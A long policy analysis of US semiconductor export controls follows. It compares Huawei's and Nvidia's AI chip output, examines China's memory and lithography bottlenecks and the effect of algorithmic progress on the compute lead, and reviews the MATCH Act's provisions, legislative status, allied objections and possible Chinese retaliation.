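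A shortage of tools can cause a shortage of memory. CXMT needs scanners, etchers and deposition tools to make DRAM, and special etchers to cut the vertical holes through each stack. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links the company's difficulties to restrictions on importing critical equipment. Differences between American and Japanese rules may matter most for AI when they apply to these memory tools. Epoch AI lists Lam Research's etchers for the vertical holes as controlled and Tokyo Electron's as not. Restricting the tools that help CXMT make HBM would probably affect AI output more, at least for now, than restricting one more immersion scanner for SMIC.

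### Chinese and American output

Early estimates of Huawei's output varied widely because they counted different things. The US government said Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, a figure that depended on more than 2.9 million TSMC dies that Huawei had stockpiled by getting around export controls. The government's figure was probably closer to what Huawei could make with dies made in China.

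Forecasts for 2026 can also be confusing because some count dies and others count chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gave an early forecast of up to 1.6 million dies, including inventory. If each chip used two dies, that would be at most 800,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is now 1.5 million chips, which agrees with a Wall Street Journal report on Huawei's expectations.

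| | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips | 880,000 |
| Nvidia | 4.5 million chips | 5.9 million chips | 23 million |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia and that each delivers roughly a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip, for a total gap of about 25-fold. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's share would reach only 6%.

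Counting other companies wouldn't change the comparison much. Even if Cambricon met its target, the two Chinese companies would together make 2 million chips. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Cambricon's recent sales missed expectations because chips were in short supply. An estimate of more than 14 million AI chips from US companies in 2025 is about three times Nvidia's sales that year, so it presumably includes chips from other US designers such as Google and AMD.

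The size of the gap depends on how you measure a chip. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 at peak arithmetic, but it has only twice the memory bandwidth of the better version of the 950, and bandwidth matters more when a model is generating text. Assuming prices of $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also connects up to 8,192 chips into one system in its newest design, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But Huawei's software is much less mature, so its customers probably get less of the advertised performance. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

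Huawei's AI chips are improving quickly, but Nvidia's are improving faster. In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in peak performance per chip to grow from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold in 2027.

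The 25-fold gap compares the computing power that the two industries produce in a year. The gap in what American and Chinese AI developers can use is probably smaller, because Chinese companies also own Nvidia chips that they bought legally or smuggled, and they rent others in foreign data centres.

### How much of China's output depends on foreign suppliers

The table divides Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 by the source of the memory. The last column is based on Epoch's performance figures for each chip, with the figure for the older 910C found by subtraction.

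| Chip and memory source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, with slower memory that may come from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C, with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, with smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

About a third of the chips therefore use foreign HBM, and those chips provide about 43% of the computing power. Chinese firms stockpiled roughly 13 million HBM stacks just before US controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. TSMC also made many of the logic dies in the 910C. The smuggling estimate is very rough and rests partly on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung products.

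Half of the chips, the 950PRs, avoid the HBM shortage by using a slower kind of memory. Huawei sells them for the first stage of answering a query, when the chip reads the prompt, because that stage needs less memory bandwidth. It saves its HBM for the 950DT.

The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that the company was making HBM3E in small quantities. In late October, Reuters' sources expected limited production to begin within two months, and one said the memory performed more like the older HBM3, according to Popa. A month later, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, while Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026). CXMT might have supplied an older type of HBM, or more of Huawei's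 supply might be foreign than Epoch AI assumes. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's output would fall from 3.8% to 3.3% of Nvidia's.

If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia.

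Chinese fabs depend almost entirely on foreign tools, because they print advanced chips with imported scanners. But a complete halt to new scanner sales would do little to Huawei's output in the next year or two, because the fabs can keep using the scanners they already own. By the arithmetic above, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need about 4,500 wafers a month, which would occupy one and a half scanners, or four or five under the more pessimistic lithography assumptions. SMIC's whole advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month would need about 20 scanners, or 60 under the pessimistic assumptions. An estimated 350 advanced scanners are already running in China, although many of those are in memory fabs or in fabs making older chips.

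Losing ASML's servicing could do more, and it would affect two terms in the formula. Breakdowns would reduce the number of exposures each machine could make, and optics drifting out of alignment would worsen overlay, lowering the yield of the multiple patterning that 7 nm chips need. The Chinese government could respond by giving AI chips priority on the best machines and using the others for parts. Phone makers and carmakers would run short of chips first, so a service ban might take a long time to affect AI chips even if it quickly damaged the rest of the industry.

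### Chinese lithography and ways around it

China hopes eventually to do without ASML, but it has fallen behind the schedule in its 2015 roadmap. In autumn 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP reported that no Chinese company had a commercially viable immersion or EUV machine. Customers have been testing a Chinese 28 nm immersion machine, but it has yet to appear in mass production. Epoch AI doesn't expect China's advanced lithography machines to arrive until after 2030.

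A Chinese immersion scanner could matter for AI even if it were slow. Five machines running at a third of the NXT:1980Di's speed could print all of Huawei's 2026 Ascend 950s under the main assumptions above. Precision and reliability would be harder to achieve. A machine good enough for 28 nm chips, most of which need few double exposures, may not align patterns well enough for 7 nm. But even a mediocre machine would give SMIC some protection against losing ASML's parts and engineers, because SMIC could use it for less demanding layers and save the imported scanners for the finest ones.

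The lack of EUV affects the quality of China's chips more than the number it can make. SMIC's most advanced process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold difference in density to last through 2030. The difference explains only part of the sevenfold gap in performance per chip between Nvidia and Huawei. The rest comes from Nvidia's larger dies, higher power and better designs, which Huawei could partly copy without EUV.

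Huawei's long-term plan is to stack logic dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but two layers hold almost twice as many in the same area. Huawei reports that its first phone chip made this way, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than the previous one. The first Ascend chip to use the method is due in 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser dies in 2028.

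Stacking worsens the yield problem because both dies have to work. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, about half of stacks made from two small phone dies would work, but only about 1% of stacks made from two 800 mm² dies would. Testing the dies first and stacking only good ones would avoid much of this loss, if the bonding is reliable.

The machines that bond the dies are mostly outside the export controls. Epoch AI names the Dutch company Besi and Austria's EV Group as leading suppliers. Besi made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter, although its customers also use the machines for other purposes. A policy aimed mainly at lithography would leave this route open. US controls partly restrict it by covering some of the tools that etch and fill the vertical connections between layers, which taller stacks need.

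### Whether tool controls preserve the lead

People who favour stricter controls argue that a tool does more for China than an imported AI chip, because the tool helps make new chips for years while the chip provides a fixed amount of computing power until it wears out or becomes obsolete. The House committee similarly argues that foreign tools let China build up its ability to make advanced chips and, later, the tools themselves.

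A chipmaking tool adds to China's AI computing power only if it relieves a shortage. A scanner that SMIC installed in 2024 may have added very little to AI output so far, because memory ran out first. It could add much more later. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory over Huawei's Chinese suppliers to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. If Huawei then puts more logic in each chip to make better use of its memory, SMIC's wafer output could become the limit, and the scanners China bought in 2023 and 2024 would already be in place. Governments can't take those machines back, so controls on new sales now would have less effect than they would have had in 2022.

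Future tool sales could make the largest difference in memory. CXMT's HBM capacity could grow tenfold between the end of 2026 and 2030. In a more optimistic case, in which China's total HBM capacity grows 18-fold, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is 12–18% of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but at least 13 times Huawei's total output in 2026. Growth on that scale would require many new etching, deposition and inspection tools, and it is unknown how many of them Chinese toolmakers could supply. Tool controls could therefore plausibly determine whether China's output in 2030 is a few per cent of Nvidia's or well over a tenth of it, while making little difference to who is ahead.

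Critics reply that controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency, and HBM supports their case. Popa reports that after the United States restricted HBM in December 2024, Chinese companies began buying it through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the normal price. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20–50% as memory costs rose. CXMT can therefore fund its learning by selling memory it makes at a 20–30% yield, which few buyers would want if they could order from SK Hynix.

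Controls on finished AI chips have a similar effect on Huawei. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that in China "we have now dropped to zero", according to Tom's Hardware, and Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). With more customers, Huawei finds and fixes more faults in its software. But this argument applies mainly to chips, because selling Nvidia's chips to China would take customers from Huawei, whereas selling tools to SMIC and CXMT would help Huawei supply its customers. Someone could therefore consistently support looser controls on chips and tighter controls on tools.

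China could also become self-sufficient without catching up to the United States. Huawei can lead the Chinese market while producing only a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, because the controls have kept most of Nvidia's output out of that market.

Another reasonable objection is that lost Chinese revenue leaves American companies with less to spend on research, which would eventually slow the improvement of American chips. Toolmakers do spend heavily on research, but there is little sign of this effect in the compute lead so far. Applied Materials has increased its research spending even as its Chinese revenue slipped, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell about 30% more chips in 2026 than in 2025 despite losing the Chinese market.

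The lead also depends on companies outside the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung earned 50% and 33% of worldwide HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, while Micron, a US company, earned 18% (Popa). The three memory makers will together spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new plants by 2030. Demand for AI chips is funding most of this spending, so losing some tool sales to China is unlikely to slow it.

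### Whether better algorithms make the lead less important

If developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power, a lead in chips may be worth less than it looks. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) made this case early, showing that the Chinese company Tencent had trained Hunyuan-Large, then one of the best open models, on Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip that US rules still allowed in China. It did so partly by using a design that activates only some of the model for each word, and by storing numbers with fewer digits. DeepSeek likewise needed just 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, according to Epoch AI. Both cases show that good software can compensate for weaker chips, but the chips were American designs made by TSMC, so neither shows that Chinese developers could manage with what SMIC and CXMT can make.

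The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. In December 2026 its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing Anthropic used to train its models. The largest models may not be among those trained below 10²⁶ operations, as a commenter points out on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

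Huawei makes enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. An Ascend 950 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Assuming a developer achieves 30% of that rate, each chip would do about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, and the run would take about 43,000 chips. Huawei should make around 320,000 of the version with HBM in 2026. DeepSeek's trouble with Ascend chips suggests that it is harder to get them to work together than to produce enough of them.

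The faster algorithms improve, the sooner a developer with less computing power can match a rival's current models. Suppose a Chinese developer has one twenty-fifth of an American rival's computing power and can use equally good algorithms as they become known. The table shows how many years the developer would need to match a model the rival has today, calculated as log 25 ÷ log of the yearly improvement factor.

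| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Source of the estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, cited by MIRI | 2.9 years |
| About 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.8 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low end | 1.2 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 0.8 years |

The 2024 study covers 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models across many tests. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the most efficient models from 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages of training. Its higher figures would mean that a 25-fold lead delays a competitor by about a year. The American developer would also have advanced by then, so China would remain about a year behind.

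This calculation leaves out the computing power researchers need to test ideas for better algorithms. In the same post that describes how little compute most Claude models needed for training, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's spending is consistent with that view. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

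*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In this model, a developer with equal labour and a twenty-fifth of the compute would progress a little less than a quarter as fast. The exponents are rough, but the model shows why compute can matter even when each training run is small. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also models algorithmic progress as slowing when compute grows more slowly. In addition, some improvements help only at large scale. Epoch AI estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives a 10- to 50-fold gain in large models.

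Chinese developers can avoid part of this disadvantage by adopting methods that American researchers publish or that leak. American companies are publishing less about how they train their models, which makes copying harder, but a follower still avoids many failed experiments. The lead in compute probably does more to help American developers keep discovering new methods first than to stop Chinese developers from using them later.

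Automating AI research could make the lead more valuable. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. The number of automated researchers a company can run would then depend on how many chips it has. In Greenblatt's formula, computing power would determine both the labour term and the research compute term, so a developer with a twenty-fifth of the chips could fall behind much faster than the formula suggests when the researchers are human.

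## Proposals to bring allied suppliers under the same rules

The US government chose to exempt most Japanese and Dutch chipmaking tools from its rules, so Congress can end the exemption. The MATCH Act would end it for any country that doesn't adopt equivalent restrictions. On 8 December 2026, congressional negotiators published an annual defence bill that includes a softened version of the act.

### How the act would work

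The April 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a substitute for the original bill, has four main stages:

1. Within 90 days, the Commerce and State Departments, working with the Energy and Defense Departments, identify "key chokepoint" tools and "key" Chinese facilities. They also list the US controls that allied governments don't match.
2. Diplomats ask those governments for country-wide controls on the chokepoint tools, a policy of normally refusing sales to key facilities, and a licence requirement for servicing equipment there. The talks begin as soon as the act becomes law, before the lists are ready.
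3. Within 240 days, officials either certify to Congress that every supplier country has adopted matching controls or name the ones that haven't.
4. The Commerce Department extends US controls to tools, components and servicing from the countries on that list.

A country counts as a supplier if it makes chokepoint tools or components for them. Germany would probably qualify because of Carl Zeiss SMT's optics, even though none of the five largest toolmakers is German. One country could prevent the certification by refusing, but the new US controls would not then apply to exports from allies that had complied.

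An ally's rules could differ from the American ones if they had "the same practical effect". US officials could lift their controls on a country that complied, but would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that it had weakened its rules. Under the text, lenient licensing would count as weakening. This could affect the Netherlands, which requires licences for machines like the NXT:1980i but seems to have granted many.

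The "key" facilities include Chinese fabs that make advanced chips and facilities belonging to SMIC, YMTC and CXMT, the companies named in a 2022 defence law. The wording is ambiguous about whether all fabs owned by these three companies are covered or only those that US rules already restrict.

The proposed restrictions would also cover every facility belonging to a Chinese toolmaker. NAURA and AMEC make chipmaking machines rather than chips, but a Japanese or German company would face the same restrictions on sending them parts as on supplying an advanced fab. American suppliers already face restrictions on most such parts.

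Servicing is broadly defined to include repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and passing on good maintenance practice. The text requires a licence for this work but is less clear about how often officials should refuse one. The definition of country-wide controls includes a presumption of denial for exports but only a licence requirement for servicing. A later clause requires officials to review service applications "under the same standard", which may mean that they should normally refuse those as well.

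### Whether 240 days is enough

If the president signed a law with this schedule on 31 December 2026, officials would have to identify the tools and facilities by 31 March 2027. Allies would have until 28 August to adopt matching controls. The Commerce Department could extend that deadline once, by up to 60 days, to 27 October.

To get the extension, the department would need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy Departments. They would have to certify that allied governments were taking concrete steps to match the US rules, and explain what they were doing to prevent stockpiling in the meantime.

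Japan needed just over nine months after the US rules of October 2022 to bring its own controls into force, and the Netherlands needed longer. A 240-day deadline would therefore be tight even for a government that wanted to cooperate. The extension would give it about ten months.

Allowing more time for diplomacy also lets Chinese fabs buy more machines. ASML plans capacity for roughly 170 immersion scanners in 2027, or about 110 in 240 days. If Chinese buyers took a third of those 110, they would add about 37 machines to the estimated 350 advanced lithography tools already running in China.

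### How the terms changed

| | As introduced, April 2026 | House substitute, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US rules | 150 days | 240 days, plus one extension of up to 60 |
| Tools named for country-wide control | Immersion DUV scanners and cryogenic etchers | Immersion DUV scanners and everything in 3B001 and 3B002 |
| Chinese chip companies named | SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Hua Hong and Huawei | SMIC, YMTC and CXMT, through an earlier law |

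A summary by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, gives the 150-day deadline. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* lists the five companies. Hua Hong and Huawei could still face restrictions under the substitute if they ran advanced fabs.

Cryogenic etchers chill the wafer to cut very deep, narrow holes, which makes them useful for NAND with many layers. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make them. An amendment removed the blanket ban on these machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The amended version would still let officials ban them if they found that no Chinese company made a comparable machine in high volume. Even without such a ban, YMTC's advanced fabs couldn't easily buy one, because those fabs would face restrictions on every kind of tool.

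The substitute would also expire after five years. A foreign toolmaker might wait that long instead of redesigning its machines to avoid American parts. But China's chipmakers could treat the law as temporary and focus on keeping their existing machines running until it expired.

### Where the bill stands

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026 with five Republican and five Democratic cosponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the substitute, with further amendments, by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50.

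Supporters then attached the act to the annual defence bill. This gave it a much better chance of becoming law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Faisal reports that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include the act and two bills on AI chips, which was the last approval the negotiators needed.

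The House passed its own version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026), so the narrow margin is weak evidence of how much support export controls had. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) and House negotiators released the final compromise on 8 December.

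On the same day, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the act might slip to the following year. That article came out in the morning, European time, while the negotiated defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is time-stamped 5:30 p.m. in Washington. The bill therefore superseded the report, at least on whether the act would be included.

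The act was not yet law on 8 December, when Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote as soon as that week. The Senate would also have to pass the bill, and the president would have to sign it. If the bill were delayed into January, it would lapse when the new Congress began, and supporters would have to introduce the act again in a Congress where the Republicans no longer control both chambers.

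In the best available account of the softened version, Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that it would still require a ban on using US technology in exports of several critical advanced tools that China can now buy. This suggests that it covers fewer machines than the April text and restricts them based on the American technology inside them. It is unclear from McGuire's description how much of the April text on servicing, deadlines and Chinese toolmakers survived.

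### How US law would reach an allied machine

The ordinary de minimis rule doesn't cover a Japanese machine with 20% controlled American content. The April text uses a threshold of zero to define the items it covers, so one controlled American part would be enough to include the machine.

The machine would still be covered without any American parts, because the text also applies to foreign products containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology. US officials already presume this about every chip, so the Commerce Department has most of the legal theory it needs. The main change would be removing the exemption for machines shipped from Japan.

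A second method would leave the Japanese or Dutch machine outside US jurisdiction and restrict the US parts that go into it. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes DUV light sources in San Diego. The Commerce Department could allow Cymer to send a light source to the Netherlands on the condition that ASML not install it in a scanner bound for certain Chinese fabs. This method is easier to defend legally because the government would be setting conditions on a product leaving the United States. It also fits McGuire's description of the December text.

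The third method, which the House Select Committee on the CCP suggested for servicing, relies on the existing ban on work on illegally exported equipment. The April text lists "clarifying" that ban as an option, which could put a foreign engineer in breach of US law even if the work involved no American parts.

Whichever method it chose, the department would have to write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers and component suppliers, explaining the new rules and the penalties. Recipients would then have difficulty claiming they didn't know the rules. The text also preserves a provision of existing law that exempts export rules from the usual court review of regulations, so a foreign company would have few ways to challenge them in an American court.

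### Where enforcement could fail

Large shipments would be hard to hide. Immersion scanners are enormous, need months of support after delivery and come mainly from ASML, which publishes its sales by region. Tokyo Electron sells more machines, but it is also a public company with American customers. Either company would risk far more than its Chinese business by openly defying US law.

Penalizing allied suppliers is difficult because the United States also depends on them. The strongest penalty would be to cut ASML off from American components. That could stop it from making EUV machines as well as older ones, and American chipmakers and TSMC's fab in Arizona need those machines. A US president would be reluctant to carry out a threat that slowed the production of Nvidia's chips. Fines are a more credible threat, but the Dutch government might refuse to help collect the evidence for them.

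Foreign toolmakers could also buy fewer American parts. This wouldn't remove their machines from US jurisdiction while the presumption about chips applied, but it would weaken the second method, because the Commerce Department can withhold only parts that come from the United States or use its technology. Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, makes DUV light sources that compete with Cymer's. Switching light sources takes years of testing, and the Japanese government could be pressured to restrict the replacement. Smaller components are easier to replace, and American suppliers might lose those orders permanently even if the act expired after five years.

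Servicing is harder to police than sales. A visiting engineer may leave no customs record, remote advice is even less visible, and a Chinese company could hire the foreign supplier's former employees. A licence requirement would probably stop ASML from openly running its repair operation for restricted fabs, but it would be less effective against small firms that clean chambers or replace pumps.

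A 1996 EU law forbids European companies to obey certain foreign measures. The EU could add the MATCH Act to the law's list, and ASML would then face penalties in Europe if it followed the US rules and in the United States if it didn't. But the EU added renewed US sanctions on Iran to the list in 2018, and large European companies such as the oil company Total left Iran anyway. ASML depends more on American suppliers and customers than Total did, so it would probably comply too.

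The Dutch government's more practical option is to adopt its own version of the controls before the deadline. It did something similar in 2024, when it put the NXT:1980i on the Dutch list and kept control over the licences. The April text would leave less room for this, because US officials would judge the practical effect of Dutch licensing as well as the wording of the list.

### Support and opposition

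Shepardson and Freifeld report that Baumgartner said the act would stop China from buying the world's most advanced chipmaking machines. This is misleading for lithography, because the Dutch government already restricts EUV machines and the best immersion scanners. The act's main target is the next most advanced machine, the NXT:1980i.

Supporters of the proposals want to restrict whole companies rather than individual fabs. Broadband Breakfast reports that SMIC or Hua Hong can order a machine for an older fab and later move it to a more advanced one. If all of a company's fabs face the same rules, a supplier doesn't have to guess where the machine will end up, but some fabs making ordinary chips lose access too. Supporters also want American and allied toolmakers to face the same restrictions.

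#### The Netherlands and the EU

The Dutch government's main objection to the Match Act is about sovereignty. "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy," the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said before flying to Washington in December to lobby against the act. He also said that the Netherlands "cannot accept this law coming into effect" (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*).

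The government has also tried cooperation. In June it joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains, partly to show Congress that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary. In November Sjoerdsma said talks with the US government were going well. According to Darroch, a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then increased support in Congress for restrictions on chip technology. The scandal was about AI chips, but the MATCH Act was in the same group of bills.

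Quell reports that Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. That only slightly exaggerates the effect of the April text. The act would automatically put every immersion scanner under country-wide control, and it could also cover dry DUV scanners because no Chinese company makes comparable machines in high volume. ASML could still supply existing foreign-owned fabs in China, and perhaps sell some less critical products to others. A shorter list in the December text could let ASML keep much more of its business in China.

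Estimates of the financial damage vary accordingly. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, nearly all of ASML's expected business in China for the year. Darroch reports that JP Morgan cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. China provides about a fifth of ASML's sales, so the bank seems to expect some Chinese sales to continue, other customers to buy some of the machines, or China's share to fall even without the act.

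The Dutch government is also seeking support in Brussels, according to DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*. 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports that some Dutch members of parliament want protection at the European level. The EU has a stake beyond ASML because many of the companies that sell components to Chinese toolmakers, and could lose those sales, are European. But national governments make licensing decisions, which limits what EU officials can offer Washington in return for a softer law.

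#### Japan

Japan has more to lose from the rules on named buyers than from a longer list of country-wide controls. Under the April text, YMTC's advanced fabs would lose access to all of Tokyo Electron's machines, even its coater/developers.

Japan might find it easier than the Netherlands to accept a deal on specific machines, because its toolmakers sell many kinds and would lose sales of only some. Restrictions on sales to SMIC, YMTC and CXMT would be harder for Japan to accept, since together the three companies buy most kinds of tool. Japan's membership in Pax Silica doesn't commit it to matching the US Entity List.

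#### The toolmakers

ASML has called the act a bad idea and says a forced cutoff would make Chinese toolmaking develop faster, according to a report from the trade publication Digitimes relayed by 快科技. But the April text would also cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign components, which would slow them down.

American toolmakers have mixed interests, because the act would restrict their foreign competitors but could also cost them sales of their own in China.

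The April text gives American companies some protection by stating that nothing in the act should be read as directing officials to impose controls on them alone while allied rules are weaker in practice. If the attempt to control allied tools failed, the Commerce Department could cite this clause as a reason not to tighten the US rules either. That would be hard to reconcile with another part of the text, which requires the department to tighten those rules within 240 days.

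### Chinese retaliation

When Congress moved in July to add the three bills to the defence bill, the Chinese government called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). This objection is strongest for older chips, because foreign carmakers and electronics companies buy many of them from Chinese fabs. It is weaker for Huawei's AI processors, which few companies outside China depend on.

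China could respond by restricting materials. It supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy and about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Even the smaller share matters, because a fab needs every chemical and part in its process, however little it spends on each. Buyers can eventually find other sources for many of these inputs, but until then a shortage could hurt allied toolmakers and chipmakers that had no part in the US decision.

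China set a recent precedent in October 2025, when it announced licence requirements for some foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The measure closely resembled the American de minimis rule, but with a far lower threshold than the usual 25%. China suspended it weeks later as part of the trade deal that also paused the US Affiliates Rule.

The Chinese government can also pressure companies directly, as it did with Micron in 2023. Under rules from 2021, it can order companies in China not to comply with foreign laws it considers unjustified, and Chinese customers can sue for losses. ASML's Chinese subsidiaries could therefore face claims for obeying the MATCH Act. But punishing ASML severely would be risky for China, because Chinese fabs still need whatever parts and service the company can legally provide.

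Retaliation is one reason a White House might prefer a regulation to a statute. The Commerce Department could suspend the Affiliates Rule when doing so became useful in trade talks, but under the April text it would have only one extension of up to 60 days. Officials could still interpret "the same practical effect" loosely to avoid a confrontation with an ally, but they would have to explain that to Congress.

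### The alternatives

The table shows what each policy would mean for an etching machine that YMTC wants for an advanced NAND line.

| Policy | Tokyo Electron | Lam Research | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act, as in April | Could rarely sell it | Could rarely sell it | Conflict with allies and retaliation by China |
| Negotiated alignment | Could rarely sell it, if Japan agreed | Could rarely sell it | Allies may agree slowly or to less |
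| Controls on components for Chinese toolmakers | Could still sell it | Would still need a licence | Many small suppliers to monitor |
| Looser American controls | Could still sell it | Could sell it more easily | YMTC gets more equipment |
| Status quo | Could still sell it | Would still need a licence | The gap remains |

Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, want the United States to persuade its partners to adopt common controls. Negotiation worked in 2023, when Japan and the Netherlands both adopted country-wide controls. Their own customs officers and courts can enforce these controls without disputes over US jurisdiction. Companies are also less likely to replace American parts in response to a control their own government chose.

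But neither country has matched the US restrictions on named buyers, despite years of requests. The MATCH Act also starts with negotiation, so it differs mainly in what happens if the talks fail. A credible threat might persuade the Dutch government to agree to more than it otherwise would. It could also make agreement harder, since a minister who has told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" can't easily be seen giving in.

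The second alternative would restrict the components that Chinese toolmakers use to build competing machines, but still allow most sales of finished machines to China. Allied toolmakers would keep most of their revenue and might welcome a control that slowed their rivals, so this proposal would be easier to negotiate than a ban on scanners. However, it would do little to limit China's AI chip production in the next few years, because SMIC and CXMT could keep buying foreign machines. Enforcement would also involve hundreds of suppliers of pumps, valves and lasers, some of whose products have ordinary industrial uses.

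*Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) argues that American and allied servicing is helping China develop its own immersion lithography tools, and that the US could respond using its existing export rules. This would avoid waiting for Congress, but the Netherlands would still object to American rules on Dutch engineers, whether they came from a new law or a new interpretation of an old one.

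Loosening American controls would remove much of the unfairness without requiring allies to act, but it would probably weaken the allied controls. Japan and the Netherlands restricted their companies largely because the United States asked them to, and they would have little reason to continue if American firms were selling the same machines. A narrower change would let American suppliers sell only what a foreign company could legally provide. The existing case-by-case policy for some listed buyers is a step toward this, and faster decisions would make it more useful.

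Keeping the present rules avoids a new dispute with allies or China, and foreign suppliers seem to replace fairly few American sales. But the machines last for years, so every scanner or memory tool that reaches a restricted fab while governments negotiate will still be there if they later agree on stricter controls.
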